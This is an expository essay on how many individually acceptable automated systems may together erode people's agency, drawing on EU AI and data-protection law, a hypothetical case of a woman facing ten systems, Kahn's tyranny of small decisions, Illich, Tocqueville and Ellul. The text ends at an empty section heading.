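# Cumulative loss of human agency through automation: separate and joint assessment, and the trade against cheaper goods

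## What human agency is and how automation affects it

Human agency is people's capacity to direct their own lives and to share in directing their common life. It has four parts: setting one's own ends, choosing among real options, acting competently on the choice, and having a say in shared decisions. Automation is the transfer of a task or decision from a person to a machine or to software. People have automated work for centuries, often to their great benefit, but automation now covers a much wider range of tasks and decisions. Software ranks job applicants, prices loans, selects news, answers the telephone and keeps lonely people company, and sometimes one person encounters all of these in a day. The worry about cumulative loss is that these transfers, each minor or even welcome, may together leave people with far less control over their lives.

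Lists of AI risks now include the loss of human agency. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, uses "loss of human agency and autonomy" for cases in which people hand important decisions over to AI, or in which an AI system's decisions leave them with less control. It says people could feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become mentally enfeebled as a result. These harms can occur separately, since someone can feel disempowered while keeping every option, or lose a skill without noticing. It therefore helps to distinguish the parts of agency before assessing how much has been lost.

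### The four parts of agency

Most short definitions of agency cover part of it. *AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, describes agency as acting of one's own volition and freely pursuing one's own path in life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It illustrates the second ability with a farmer who has a fine harvest but stays hungry for lack of cooking skills. The four-part definition adds little to these except that it separates the parts, which is useful because any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

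Agency includes pursuing one's own ends. A man opens TikTok at ten in the evening to see a friend's clip and is still watching at midnight, wishing he were asleep. He had other things to do, knew how to close the app and still has the right to vote, but the evening served no end that he would call his own. The app's design affects how easily this happens. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) found that users felt significantly more agency and lost track of time less when the TikTok feed was altered to play videos only on request. Splitting the feed into pages had a subtler measured effect, but participants liked that change best.

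*Real options.* A car park accepts payment only through a phone app. A driver without a smartphone knows where she wants to go, drives well and voted in the last council election. She is formally free to park there, but in practice she can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the same gap between formal freedom and real options with a citizen who has the right to vote but no car, and whose nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away. The entry also points out that options need to be considered in combination. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or look after her children at home, but not both, so assessing her options one at a time would overstate what she can do.

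*Competence.* A commuter who has followed spoken directions for years may not know the way home when his phone dies, even though he wants to go home and the roads are open. Writers on capability use the term "conversion factor" for anything that affects how much a person can do with a resource. For example, a bicycle gives little mobility to someone who never learned to ride. Skill is a conversion factor that can fade with disuse.

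*A say in shared decisions.* The tenants of a block of flats used to set the heating schedule at a yearly meeting, but the landlord has now handed it to software that minimises the fuel bill. Each tenant still has her own preferences and can still buy and use a heater or a thicker jumper. But the tenants have lost their say over the building's heating, which they could only exercise together.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) analyzes this last part using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. The analysis is based on decisive coalitions, which are sets of members whose agreement settles the matter. In a committee of five that decides by simple majority, any three members can carry a motion, so there are ten possible winning trios, all of them human. If software takes two of the seats, only one of the ten trios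 consists entirely of people, although people still hold most of the seats. Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. They describe two others: people drop out of the deciding group, or software without a seat shapes which alternatives reach the members, which is agenda control. The tenants' case is an example of people dropping out. If the landlord had kept the meeting and let software draw up a shortlist of three schedules, it would have been a case of agenda control and harder to notice.

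People can keep their agency without doing everything themselves. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), meaningful agency is the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, which does not require supervising every action. Chin and colleagues likewise hold that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a driver who follows directions still chooses her destination, though she no longer chooses the turns. Whether this is a loss depends partly on whether she can still choose her own route when the directions are bad.

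### Well-being, autonomy and the feeling of control

Agency is distinct from well-being, though the two are easy to confuse because they usually rise and fall together. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, the economist Amartya Sen treated them as two perspectives on a person, neither reducible to the other. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice in dangerous places exercises agency but ends up worse off. Conversely, an institution can keep its residents warm, fed and content while deciding everything for them.

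A later example, in Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), separates getting what one wants from choosing it. Natasha has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities lock her in, she loses both the outing and the choice. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they still violate what Sen calls the process aspect of her freedom, as distinct from its opportunity aspect. Similarly, software that always picks the film a customer would have picked takes no opportunity from her. If she can switch it off, it hardly coerces her either, and the comparison with Natasha fails. If an institution imposes the pick and allows no refusal, the objection to the process remains, however accurate the prediction.

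In philosophy, "autonomy" is a narrower term than "agency". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentically hers. Theories of autonomy commonly set competency conditions, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, such as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and endorse them. An addicted smoker may be autonomous in general but helpless about smoking. Autonomy therefore covers a person's own ends and the inner side of competence, and on many accounts she could have it in full with hardly any options open to her. Some philosophers hold instead that someone so constrained is not autonomous, however freely she chose her situation. In engineering, *Levels of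 Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word for how far an AI agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, so a gain in the machine's autonomy may be a loss in the user's agency.

The feeling of control is a third thing, and the evidence suggests that asking people about it may be an unreliable way to measure agency. The two studies in *The Illusion of Control* tested a social media feed with settings to adjust it. Viewers were more satisfied when the settings were present, whether or not they did anything, and often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations. Satisfaction is no better as a proxy for agency. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found that chatbot users were satisfied with their exchanges but felt much less in charge of them, a gap of 0.72 standard deviations.

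*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the richest account of how agency feels. It draws on diaries, interviews and visits to the homes and offices of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Participants most commonly reported a stronger sense of agency. One father in Singapore, who had not known what to ask about support for his autistic son, said he could now test whether the clinicians were worth their expertise. Few participants felt better able to influence the labour market, government or the technology itself, and the researchers, several of whom work at Google, caution that some of the perceived gains may be illusory. The sample also excludes people who tried a chatbot and gave up. Still, some of the reports describe more than a feeling, since the father did question the clinicians.

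### The user, the decision subject and the replaced worker

Definitions of automation come mostly from engineering. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines it as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to carry out. Automation is a matter of degree, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a ten-level scale for it in 2000, which Gawron reprints in *Automation in Aviation* (2019). The scale is easily applied to grocery shopping. At level 1 the shopper makes her own list. At level 4 the app proposes a single basket, at level 5 it orders that basket once she approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to cancel. At level 7 it orders and then informs her. At level 10 it buys whatever it computes to be best and ignores her.

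The scale was designed for cockpits, so it ranks only the relation between a machine and its operator. Most of the people automation affects are not operators. A benefits officer who approves each software recommendation is at level 5, but the claimant is not on the scale, because she faces a decision whether the officer or the software makes it.

Three positions therefore need separate treatment. The *user who delegates* hands over a task of her own, such as finding directions or shopping. She normally sees some of the benefit and can stop, at least at first. She mainly risks her competence and her hold on her own ends. The *decision subject* is someone an automated system makes a decision about, such as a loan applicant or a patient in a queue. She did not choose the system and usually cannot leave it, so she stands to lose real options and a say, including the chance to contest the result.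 Leslie and colleagues are concerned with this position when they warn that automated social services may undermine people's ability to make decisions about their own lives. The *replaced worker* loses a wage and the options it paid for. She may also lose some discretion. A call-centre agent who could waive a late fee had a small say in how the company treated people, and once she is gone, customers have nobody to ask for an exception.

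One system can put three people in these three positions at once, so "does it increase human agency?" is often a badly formed question. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who holds it, and the same applies to agency. A lender that automates its approvals may understand its own business better than before, while its applicants understand less about how it treats them.

### How automation enlarges agency

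For much of its history, automation has extended what people can do. A washing machine takes over hours of hauling, scrubbing and wringing. A single parent who could not combine a job with looking after her children mainly lacked time. By saving her some, the machine makes new combinations of work and childcare possible. She still chooses her own goals, and she can see for herself whether the clothes are clean. Some people lost out, including the women who took in washing for pay.

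A powered wheelchair increases agency even more clearly. Two people with equal incomes can have very unequal lives if one of them cannot walk, and the wheelchair narrows that gap by taking its user where she chooses to go. How much it narrows the gap depends on ramps, lifts and the wheelchair's price. According to the encyclopedia's entry on capability, a disabled person who must spend much of her money on a wheelchair has less left for everything else she wants to do. A cheaper wheelchair therefore increases her agency in two ways, because she can more easily afford to move around and has more money left for her other aims. Lower prices can thus add to agency and are not only a benefit to weigh against its loss.

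Translation software lets a newcomer read a tenancy agreement, follow a letter from school or apply for work in a language she barely knows. In many of these cases no human translator loses a fee, because she could never have paid one. The software gives her real options, but she relies on it for a skill she lacks, so she cannot easily judge the result. A German lawyer whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed used chatbots for translation in her practice, but remarked that they present wrong results so believably that it is hard to tell they are wrong.

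How automation affects human agency depends largely on what an organisation does with the labour it saves. In *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) accept that merely substituting machines for people reduces human agency, but argue that a better division of tasks can strengthen it. In their air traffic case, the researchers developing a support system wanted software to take the small scheduling decisions so that controllers could attend to larger, tactical ones. In their case on evacuating crowds from airports and stadiums, a participant pointed out that a venue owner could use similar technology to cut costs by having each staff member watch five times as many cameras. These are the expectations of people close to the projects, most of them on the development side, and the study did not measure what happened to the staff afterwards.

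### One person, ten areas

The difficulty appears when one person deals with many such systems. Teresa, a hypothetical 44-year-old, lives with her twelve-year-old son in a mid-sized city. She answered calls for an energy supplier until it moved the work to software. She now works part-time in a shop and claims a benefit to cover the rest of her rent. Ten areas of her life have become cheaper and more automated.

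| Area | What is cheaper or easier | What software does | Teresa's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route-finding | Free directions | Picks the route | User |
| Shopping | Lower prices, home delivery | Ranks goods, reorders staples | User |
| Job applications | Minutes to apply, no postage or travel | Screens out most applicants | Decision subject |
| Credit | Cheaper small loans, instant answers | Scores her and sets the rate | Decision subject |
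| Benefits | Claims from home, no queue | Checks eligibility, flags anomalies | Decision subject |
| Medical triage | Free advice at any hour | Ranks how urgently she needs a doctor | Decision subject |
| News | No subscription | Selects and orders the stories | User |
| Customer service | Lower bills, no waiting | Answers queries, settles refunds | Customer and replaced worker |
| Schooling | Free tutoring for her son | Sets his exercises and his maths group | Parent of a decision subject |
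| Company | Conversation for a small monthly fee | Talks with her in the evenings | User |

Teresa could defend nearly every row. The directions are good, the loan is cheaper than the last one, and her son's marks have gone up. She might say, as Boudreaux does of himself in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), that in many ways her agency has grown. In the same interview, Boudreaux warns that thousands or millions of reasonable delegations can add up until no human is really deciding anything. Both may be true of her. She can do things she couldn't do ten years ago, but she also spends much of her week working within choices that someone else's software has arranged, and she has no obvious way to object to the arrangement as a whole.

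Her case leaves two questions open. The first is whether to assess each system and each decision on its own costs and benefits, or to assess the joint effect of all ten on her life. The second is how to weigh any loss of agency against lower prices, given that the money she saves is part of what lets her choose.

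## Assessing each system separately, and the case for doing so

Separate assessment, one system or one decision at a time, is the default in law and business. When Teresa's lender buys credit-scoring software, its compliance staff check that software, a regulator may check it again, and Teresa can contest the score. None of them is responsible for assessing how the score affects her in combination with the job screening, the benefits check and seven other systems. There are good reasons to assess one system at a time, and there is also an argument that doing so misses nothing.

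### Separate assessment in law and business

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into tiers by use. It bans a few practices outright. "High-risk" uses, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, are subject to demanding requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The rules for chatbots are lighter: people must be told that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software faces hardly any requirements. The tier depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider (the company that puts it on the market) sets. Teresa's job screening, credit score and benefits check would normally count as high-risk. Her evening chatbot falls under the disclosure rule, and her route-finder belongs to no special tier.

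In July 2026 the EU amended the Act as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify its digital rules. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), still regulates AI by risk and use but delays the most demanding duties. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July and moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). National regulators still received their enforcement powers in August 2026, so each can act on the bans once its government has set it up. Teresa's lender does not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027.

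The amendment also shows how much depends on a system's declared purpose. AI can be classed as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product such as a lift. Under the new text, this covers systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, but not those meant solely for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. That distinction makes sense for preventing accidents, but a gradual loss of agency would come from automation and convenience, which the Act does not reach, at least by this route. Lawmakers can look beyond declared purpose, as they did in the amendment's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The ban still assesses each system separately, but it
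 extends to systems not intended to make such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to individual decisions. It gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with her requires it, if legislation authorises it or if she explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the outcome. Article 22 does not apply if a bank employee genuinely reviews an automated credit score before deciding, because the decision is then not solely automated. In a 2023 case about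 the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach by holding that producing an automated score already counts as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling links the actions of the bureau and the lender, but only within one loan application.

Article 22 may change as well, though the current version still applies to Teresa. The European Commission proposed a second part of the omnibus, covering the GDPR, in November 2025. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It would also let a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made the same decision. An early compromise text among the member states seems to have dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states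 agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In early December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the largest party group had paused the Parliament's work.

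Companies usually assess risk with a risk register, a table in which each row names something that could go wrong, rates its likelihood and severity, and gives it an owner. At Teresa's lender, one row might read "score disadvantages part-time workers", with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 4 out of 5. The lender would multiply these to get 12 and make the head of credit responsible for lowering the number. The register has no row for what the council's or a recruiter's software does to Teresa, and it is hard to see who at the lender would own one.

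### The argument that the whole must be beneficial

These practices rest on a four-step argument that people seldom spell out. The last step is meant to follow from the first three.

1. *Consent.* People choose each automated system or consent to it.
2. *Net benefit.* Each adoption brings more than it costs.
3. *Adding up.* The gains and losses of separate adoptions simply add.
4. *Conclusion.* So the whole is beneficial.

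The arithmetic behind separate assessment is sound. If system *i* brings benefits *bᵢ* and costs *cᵢ*, the joint effect is the sum of the differences *bᵢ − cᵢ*, which is positive if every difference is positive. If each of the ten systems is worth €40 a year to Teresa after subtracting everything she loses by it, including agency, the ten together are worth €400 a year.

Consent is mainly evidence of net benefit rather than part of that sum. People tend to know their own affairs, so a service they keep choosing is probably worth having. Consent also answers the separate complaint that somebody has wronged them. But Teresa consented in the ordinary sense to only four of the ten systems: the directions, the shopping app, the news feed and the companion. For the other six, a defender needs a weaker notion of consent. She applied for the loan and could have gone to another lender, and she can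 vote against the government that runs the benefits system. These are forms of consent to the loan and to the government, but only in a loose sense to the software.

"Net benefit" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify who benefits. Suppose automating a call centre saves 100,000 customers €5 a year each and costs twenty employees €20,000 a year each. The gain is €500,000 and the loss is €400,000, so the automation passes a net-benefit test. If the same happens in ten industries, the total gain is ten times as large. But if the losers are often the same people, some of them will end up far worse off, and this won't be visible in the total. A defender can answer that taxes and benefits exist to compensate losers. They do, but then the case for automation depends on somebody paying the compensation, and the separate assessments don't include that condition.

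The remaining assumption is that losses from separate systems simply add up. The case for separate assessment depends on this assumption most, yet it is defended least. If losses reinforce one another, or appear only past some threshold, ten systems that are each acceptable alone may be unacceptable together.

### Reasons to work one system at a time

Someone who doubts the whole argument could still favour separate assessment, partly because it can establish causes. A recruiter who wants to know whether screening software penalises older applicants can submit the same thousand applications twice, changing only the dates of birth. The researchers who altered the TikTok feed could attribute users' stronger sense of agency to their change because they had an unaltered feed to compare it with. But nobody can rerun the last ten years of Teresa's life without the ten systems. Researchers could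 compare places or age groups that automated at different speeds, but these also differ in many other ways.

The number of possible interactions makes joint assessment even harder. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. A joint assessor would need to examine only the combination that people actually live with, but that combination differs from person to person, and any software update can change it.

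Another reason to assess systems separately is that an adverse finding is of little use unless someone is responsible for acting on it. If a credit score is unlawful, a regulator can order the lender to withdraw it. But if ten systems jointly leave Teresa with too little control over her life, each provider can truthfully reply that its contribution was small. Even writers who deliberately look beyond the single system keep returning to responsibility. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government about AI agents that deal with one another, sets out to identify who can act on each risk.

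Another argument for separate assessment is that it is fairer and less likely to block good systems. If a regulator set a limit on total loss of agency and refused new systems once the limit was reached, a hospital with an excellent triage line might have to wait because retailers and lenders had already used up the allowance. The earliest systems would be admitted whether or not they were the best, and established firms would welcome a rule that kept newcomers out. Under separate assessment, the hospital is responsible only for its own triage line. It can also find out beforehand what the law requires of it, which would be difficult if its duties depended on what everyone else had installed.

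These are strong reasons to assess each system separately, and any joint assessment would have to address them. But they concern evidence and responsibility, and would be just as strong if the systems' joint effect were harmful, so we cannot conclude from them that it is harmless.

### Harms that individuals cannot contest

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) is the best-developed legal criticism. It defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes three types. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as a man whom a biased facial recognition system treats wrongly because of his skin colour. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm sets back an interest that everyone shares. In this example, that is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so the harm also affects people whose faces the system never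 scanned.

The four-step argument can accommodate collective harm, which is by definition a sum of individual harms. Societal harm is harder to fit, because Smuha holds that it goes beyond the sum of individual interests. That claim is open to doubt, since an interest that everybody has in equal treatment is still an interest of each person, and harm to it could be counted as millions of tiny losses. This makes little legal difference, because no individual would have a loss large enough to sue over.

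Smuha's more practical point is that EU law mostly relies on individuals to enforce their own rights, and that this fails in three ways. She calls the first the knowledge gap problem. People often do not notice the harm, and struggle to prove its cause when they do. Teresa's job applications mostly end in silence, and she cannot tell whether software, a person or a better candidate is the reason. Access to data helps. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers have used GDPR data requests to defend their rights at work. It also covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the pending omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of every worker in the EU. The Commission proposed the omnibus without a full impact assessment.

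The threshold problem is that a harm may be too small to be worth contesting. If the energy supplier's chatbot wrongly refuses Teresa a €6 refund, disputing it isn't worth an afternoon of her time, or of any other customer's in the same position. Smuha's egocentrism problem is that a person consents, or goes along, for her own benefit without considering the effect on others. Teresa might share her spending data for a cheaper loan. The lender can then use what it learns from people like her to price loans for people who shared nothing, and she cannot consent on their behalf, however well informed she is.

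All three problems affect Article 22, because a person has to discover that software made the decision, care enough to object, and not have waived the protection by agreeing. Smuha adds that societal harm tends to appear late and to come from repetition, and that responsibility for it is spread among the components of a system, among the people in an organisation that uses it, and among the many organisations that use such systems. She looks to environmental law for remedies that don't require an individual victim.

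Her definition requires harm to be *wrongful*, though, which limits how far it helps with the loss of agency. An election manipulated with personal data, one of her main examples, plainly meets that requirement. But a population that has willingly handed over its route-finding, shopping, news and evening company to good products at a fair price may have lost a great deal of agency without anyone being wronged. To call that a harm in her sense, one has to argue that the combined loss is wrongful although no part of it is.

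### Class actions and sector reviews

Defenders of separate assessment reply that the law already has tools for harms that individuals cannot contest alone. A class action combines many claims in one case, so a claim for the €6 refund that is not worth bringing for one customer may be worth bringing for 300,000. It can also help with proof. Statistics may show that a screening system turned away too many older applicants as a group, even when nobody can say which of them would otherwise have got an interview. Automation makes some of these cases easier, because a single piece of software has replaced hundreds of staff who each made their own mistakes. In the EU, approved bodies can sue on behalf of consumers for breaches of listed laws, including the GDPR and now the AI Act. In 2020 civil rights groups persuaded a Dutch court to strike down the legal basis for SyRI, a system that combined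 government data to look for welfare fraud.

A sector review starts from a market or industry and needs no complainant. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can investigate an entire market even if no firm in it has broken the law. A financial regulator could require every lender to report its refusal rates, which would close much of the knowledge gap for credit.

The reply succeeds against the threshold problem and does fairly well on missing knowledge, but it is weaker elsewhere. When software treats each customer differently, the members of a class have less in common, and a court may insist on separate cases. Class actions also generally require a breach of the law, and a person who validly consented has usually lost her claim. Sector reviews avoid both difficulties, but each covers only one sector. Teresa's loan, her son's maths group and her evening companion fall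 under different authorities, if any, and a clean report on each would not answer the question about her life as a whole. To answer it, the reviews would have to cover several sectors at once and examine people's control over their lives as well as prices and competition, which would make them a form of joint assessment.

### What current practice leaves out

Outsiders cannot inspect companies' risk registers, so it is hard to establish whether companies consider the loss of human agency at all. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the nearest public evidence, a set of 539 documents for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked every resulting classification. A company counted as acknowledging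 a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

Four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged loss of human agency, all of them in the information sector, which made up 18 of the 100. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 0.4% did so, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to 3.1%. Given how the sample was weighted, an estimate that low means that none of the 100 smaller companies in it mentioned this harm. Of the top 100, 41 acknowledged discrimination and 26 loss of privacy. Those harms have identifiable victims and are covered by established law, which may explain part of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because 25 companies acknowledged that AI might devalue human creativity, which is about as diffuse as any harm on the list.

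A company's failure to mention a risk in public documents is only weak evidence that it neglects the risk. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose it for show. Their sample also omits unlisted companies, including several that develop the most capable AI. And the coding records only whether a company mentioned the risk, not whether any of the four had considered its products together with those of other companies.

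Separate assessment can be defended despite these figures. No company controls the joint effect, so perhaps it does not belong in any company's register. It would then have to be recorded elsewhere, most obviously by public bodies. The framework by Reid and colleagues, dated August 2026, partly meets this need. It covers three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Each successive situation leaves fewer of the necessary controls within any one organisation's reach, and on the open internet failures can occur at the scale of whole populations.

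But the framework mainly covers failures that arise when AI agents interact with each other, not with people, and it assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents. It would cover a case where Teresa's shopping agent and a supermarket's agent together push up the price of her groceries, but not one where her shopping app, news feed and lender each narrow her choices without exchanging messages. Its scope excludes the aggregate effect on society of many systems that all work as designed. This is a reasonable limit for a guide to multi-agent failures, but it means that even an assessment across organisations can leave out the people who live among the systems.

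*Collective Societal Risks*, a 2026 analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that the law has the same omission. EU rules are built around individual harm, an identifiable incident and a clear cause. Lawful recommending, ranking and nudging can still change how a population behaves, through scale and repeated exposure. The change is gradual and difficult to tie to any one firm or breach. The board is more concerned with trade and competition than with agency. It worries that platforms decide which sellers people see, and that their algorithms can work like trade barriers. Its analysis is legal and does not measure how large these effects are. Still, it identifies the case that the four-step argument handles worst, in which every system passes its own test but the result may be bad.

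Kommerskollegium wants authorities to recognise collective risks under existing laws, chiefly the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. It does not ask for new legislation, but it wants better access to data, better tools for assessing risk and stronger supervision. The Digital Services Act provides a basis for addressing collective risks because it requires the largest platforms to assess risks to society. However, each platform assesses its own service. Stricter enforcement would improve those separate assessments, but some authority would still have to consider them together.

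## How small acceptable losses can add up to a large one

The four-step argument for separate assessment relies on the premise that the gains and losses of separate systems simply add. That premise can fail in several ways. One of the best-known cases is a railway that closed although the people who used it wanted it to stay open.

### The Ithaca railway

In the 1950s a passenger train was the only way to reach Ithaca, a small city in upstate New York, reliably in all weather, year-round. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway could not cover its costs and shut the line in May 1959, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road*, which dismayed the same travellers who had been choosing other transport. The economist Alfred Kahn used the case in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966) and attributed the closure to a difference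 in scale. Each traveller decided about one trip at a time, and no single ticket could affect the line's survival. The railway had to decide whether to run trains at all, and it based that decision on the combined effect of the travellers' choices.

Ticket sales did not measure the value of having a train available on the days when people did not take it. As a test, Kahn proposed asking each resident how much she would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. Suppose the line costs $1 million a year to run and has 10,000 occasional passengers, each of whom would pledge $120 a year but spends only $80. The railway takes in $800,000 and closes the line, although its passengers valued keeping it at $1.2 million. None of them made a mistake by driving on sunny days, because it was the better choice each time.

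If they would have pledged only $90 each, closing the line was right, even if they were sorry to lose it. Kahn's only evidence that the pledges would have exceeded the fares was his own introspection, and people can express regret without paying anything. The Ithaca case therefore explains how small choices *can* destroy something that people value at more than its cost, but it doesn't establish that this happened there. The same caution applies to the best-known extension of the idea, by the ecologist William Odum. Landowners and developers converted almost half the coastal marshland of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970, one small tract after another. In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Odum (1982) thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, but no authority ever asked them. He observed that higher levels of government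 are supposed to set limits on such decisions but often leave them to the lower levels by default.

Kahn's argument also weakens the premise about consent. A person who chooses a cheap flight over the train normally assumes that the train will still be there next time. A hundred consumers may each choose an option even though they would have voted against the combined result if asked. Big Think describes a man who mourns the decline of local shops and then orders twenty books from Amazon. He is not necessarily a hypocrite, because the order saves him money and trouble, and cancelling it would not save the bookshop.

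Customers of the energy supplier that used to employ Teresa are in much the same position. When they give the chatbot a meter reading, they are not choosing a company without telephone staff. They may want to speak to someone if the supplier bills them for a neighbour's electricity. A supplier that measures demand for human help by counting calls will miss this. It could test that demand by offering a slightly more expensive tariff that includes telephone staff. If hardly anyone bought it, Kahn's argument would be much weaker in this case.

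A service's decline can also cause further decline. The teaching site Living Economics, in its summary of Kahn's article, describes how American railways lost passengers to cars and planes, then struggled to attract capital and competent managers, so service got worse and people had more reason to drive. People might keep driving through growing congestion simply because the trains were deteriorating faster than the roads. By that stage, their choice to drive is little evidence of whether they would have chosen a country built around the car.

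### When a product removes its alternatives

Unlike a railway, walking doesn't need fares to survive, but a product can still make it impractical. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich called this a radical monopoly. In an ordinary monopoly, one company controls the supply of a product. If Coca-Cola is the only soft drink in the shops, a thirsty person can still drink water. A monopoly is radical when one type of product dominates so completely that people can no longer meet the need without it. Illich's main example was cars, which he said had practically ruled out getting around Los Angeles on foot or by bicycle, whichever make people drove. Fast vehicles pushed destinations apart, so people needed fast vehicles to reach them.

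Law and lost skill can have the same effect. Mexican families used to bury their dead with only a gravedigger and a priest as professional help. When funeral homes opened in the major cities, they had trouble finding clients because people still knew how to hold a funeral. During the 1960s the firms gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell packages, and by the time Illich wrote, legislators were making undertakers compulsory. In Massachusetts, owners had built, or taken full responsibility for building, 32% of one-family houses in 1945 but only 11% in 1970, although tools had improved. Illich blamed unions, building codes, mortgage rules and markets. Rising incomes may also explain part of the change, since many people who can afford a builder prefer one. The figures do not separate owners who could no longer build from those who no longer wanted to, and only the first group lost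 a real option.

Phone-based services could follow this path. Once most drivers pay for parking through an app, the council saves money by removing the coin machines. A clinic, school or bank that moves its bookings or services to an app can then correctly point out that nearly everyone needs a smartphone anyway, and each such move makes it harder to manage without one. People without smartphones lose a little at every step, until they need one to take part in ordinary life.

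Illich also argued that when consumer campaigns succeed in making cars safer and more durable, people depend on cars even more. Likewise, a regulator that assesses automated systems separately and makes each one accurate and fair gives people more reason to use it and organisations more reason to close the alternative. Testing is still worthwhile, since an unsafe system without an alternative would be worse, but a long series of good test results can make the alternatives disappear faster.

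The concept of radical monopoly is more useful than some of the claims Illich made around it. He counted dependence on ready-made goods as a loss almost by definition, and said little about what cars gave to people who had lived a day's walk from a doctor. He also predicted that feeding the world's growing population would worsen starvation by 1985, which did not happen. A radical monopoly may still leave people better off overall, but their continued use of the product is no longer evidence that it does.

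### Tocqueville and Ellul on the whole person

Tocqueville raised this worry in 1840, in *Democracy in America*, where he described a new kind of oppression. An elected government would look after its citizens' security, pleasures and livelihoods so thoroughly that the use of their free agency would become "less useful and less frequent". It would rarely force people to act, but its small, complicated rules would constantly restrain them. Tocqueville thought control over minor matters was more dangerous than control over great ones, because people meet it every day, no single instance is worth resisting, and they gradually give up exercising their will.

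This is a conjecture about character, which the writer had no way to measure. He was also writing about a single central power, whereas Teresa's ten systems belong to different owners with no common plan, and she could stop using several of them tomorrow.

The French thinker Jacques Ellul came closer to her situation. In *The Technological Society* (1954), he used "technique" for any standardised method of reaching a set result, including vocational guidance, propaganda and organised sport. Each specialist works on one small part of a person, leaves the rest alone and can sincerely deny doing the person any harm. Every technique, he wrote, "can assert its innocence". He compared techniques to the spotlights in a theatre, each with its own colour and direction. Nobody can predict their effect from the separate lamps, only from the object they light up. To find out whether techniques leave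 a person intact, we therefore have to look at the person they converge on. Ellul insisted that nobody plans this convergence, and many specialists don't notice it. The Frailest Thing's *The Point of Technical Convergence* (2018) suggests the smartphone as its modern symbol, since so many techniques now reach people through it.

Ellul makes perhaps the clearest early case for joint assessment, but he does not show that the combined effect is harmful. He concedes that anyone who examines the situation concretely cannot find where the attack takes place, or even what is under attack. Dividing agency into four parts helps a little, because one can then ask whether a person has fewer real options than before, or less of a say. This still does not explain how ten changes, each of them acceptable, could leave her worse off.

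### Ten losses with a price on each

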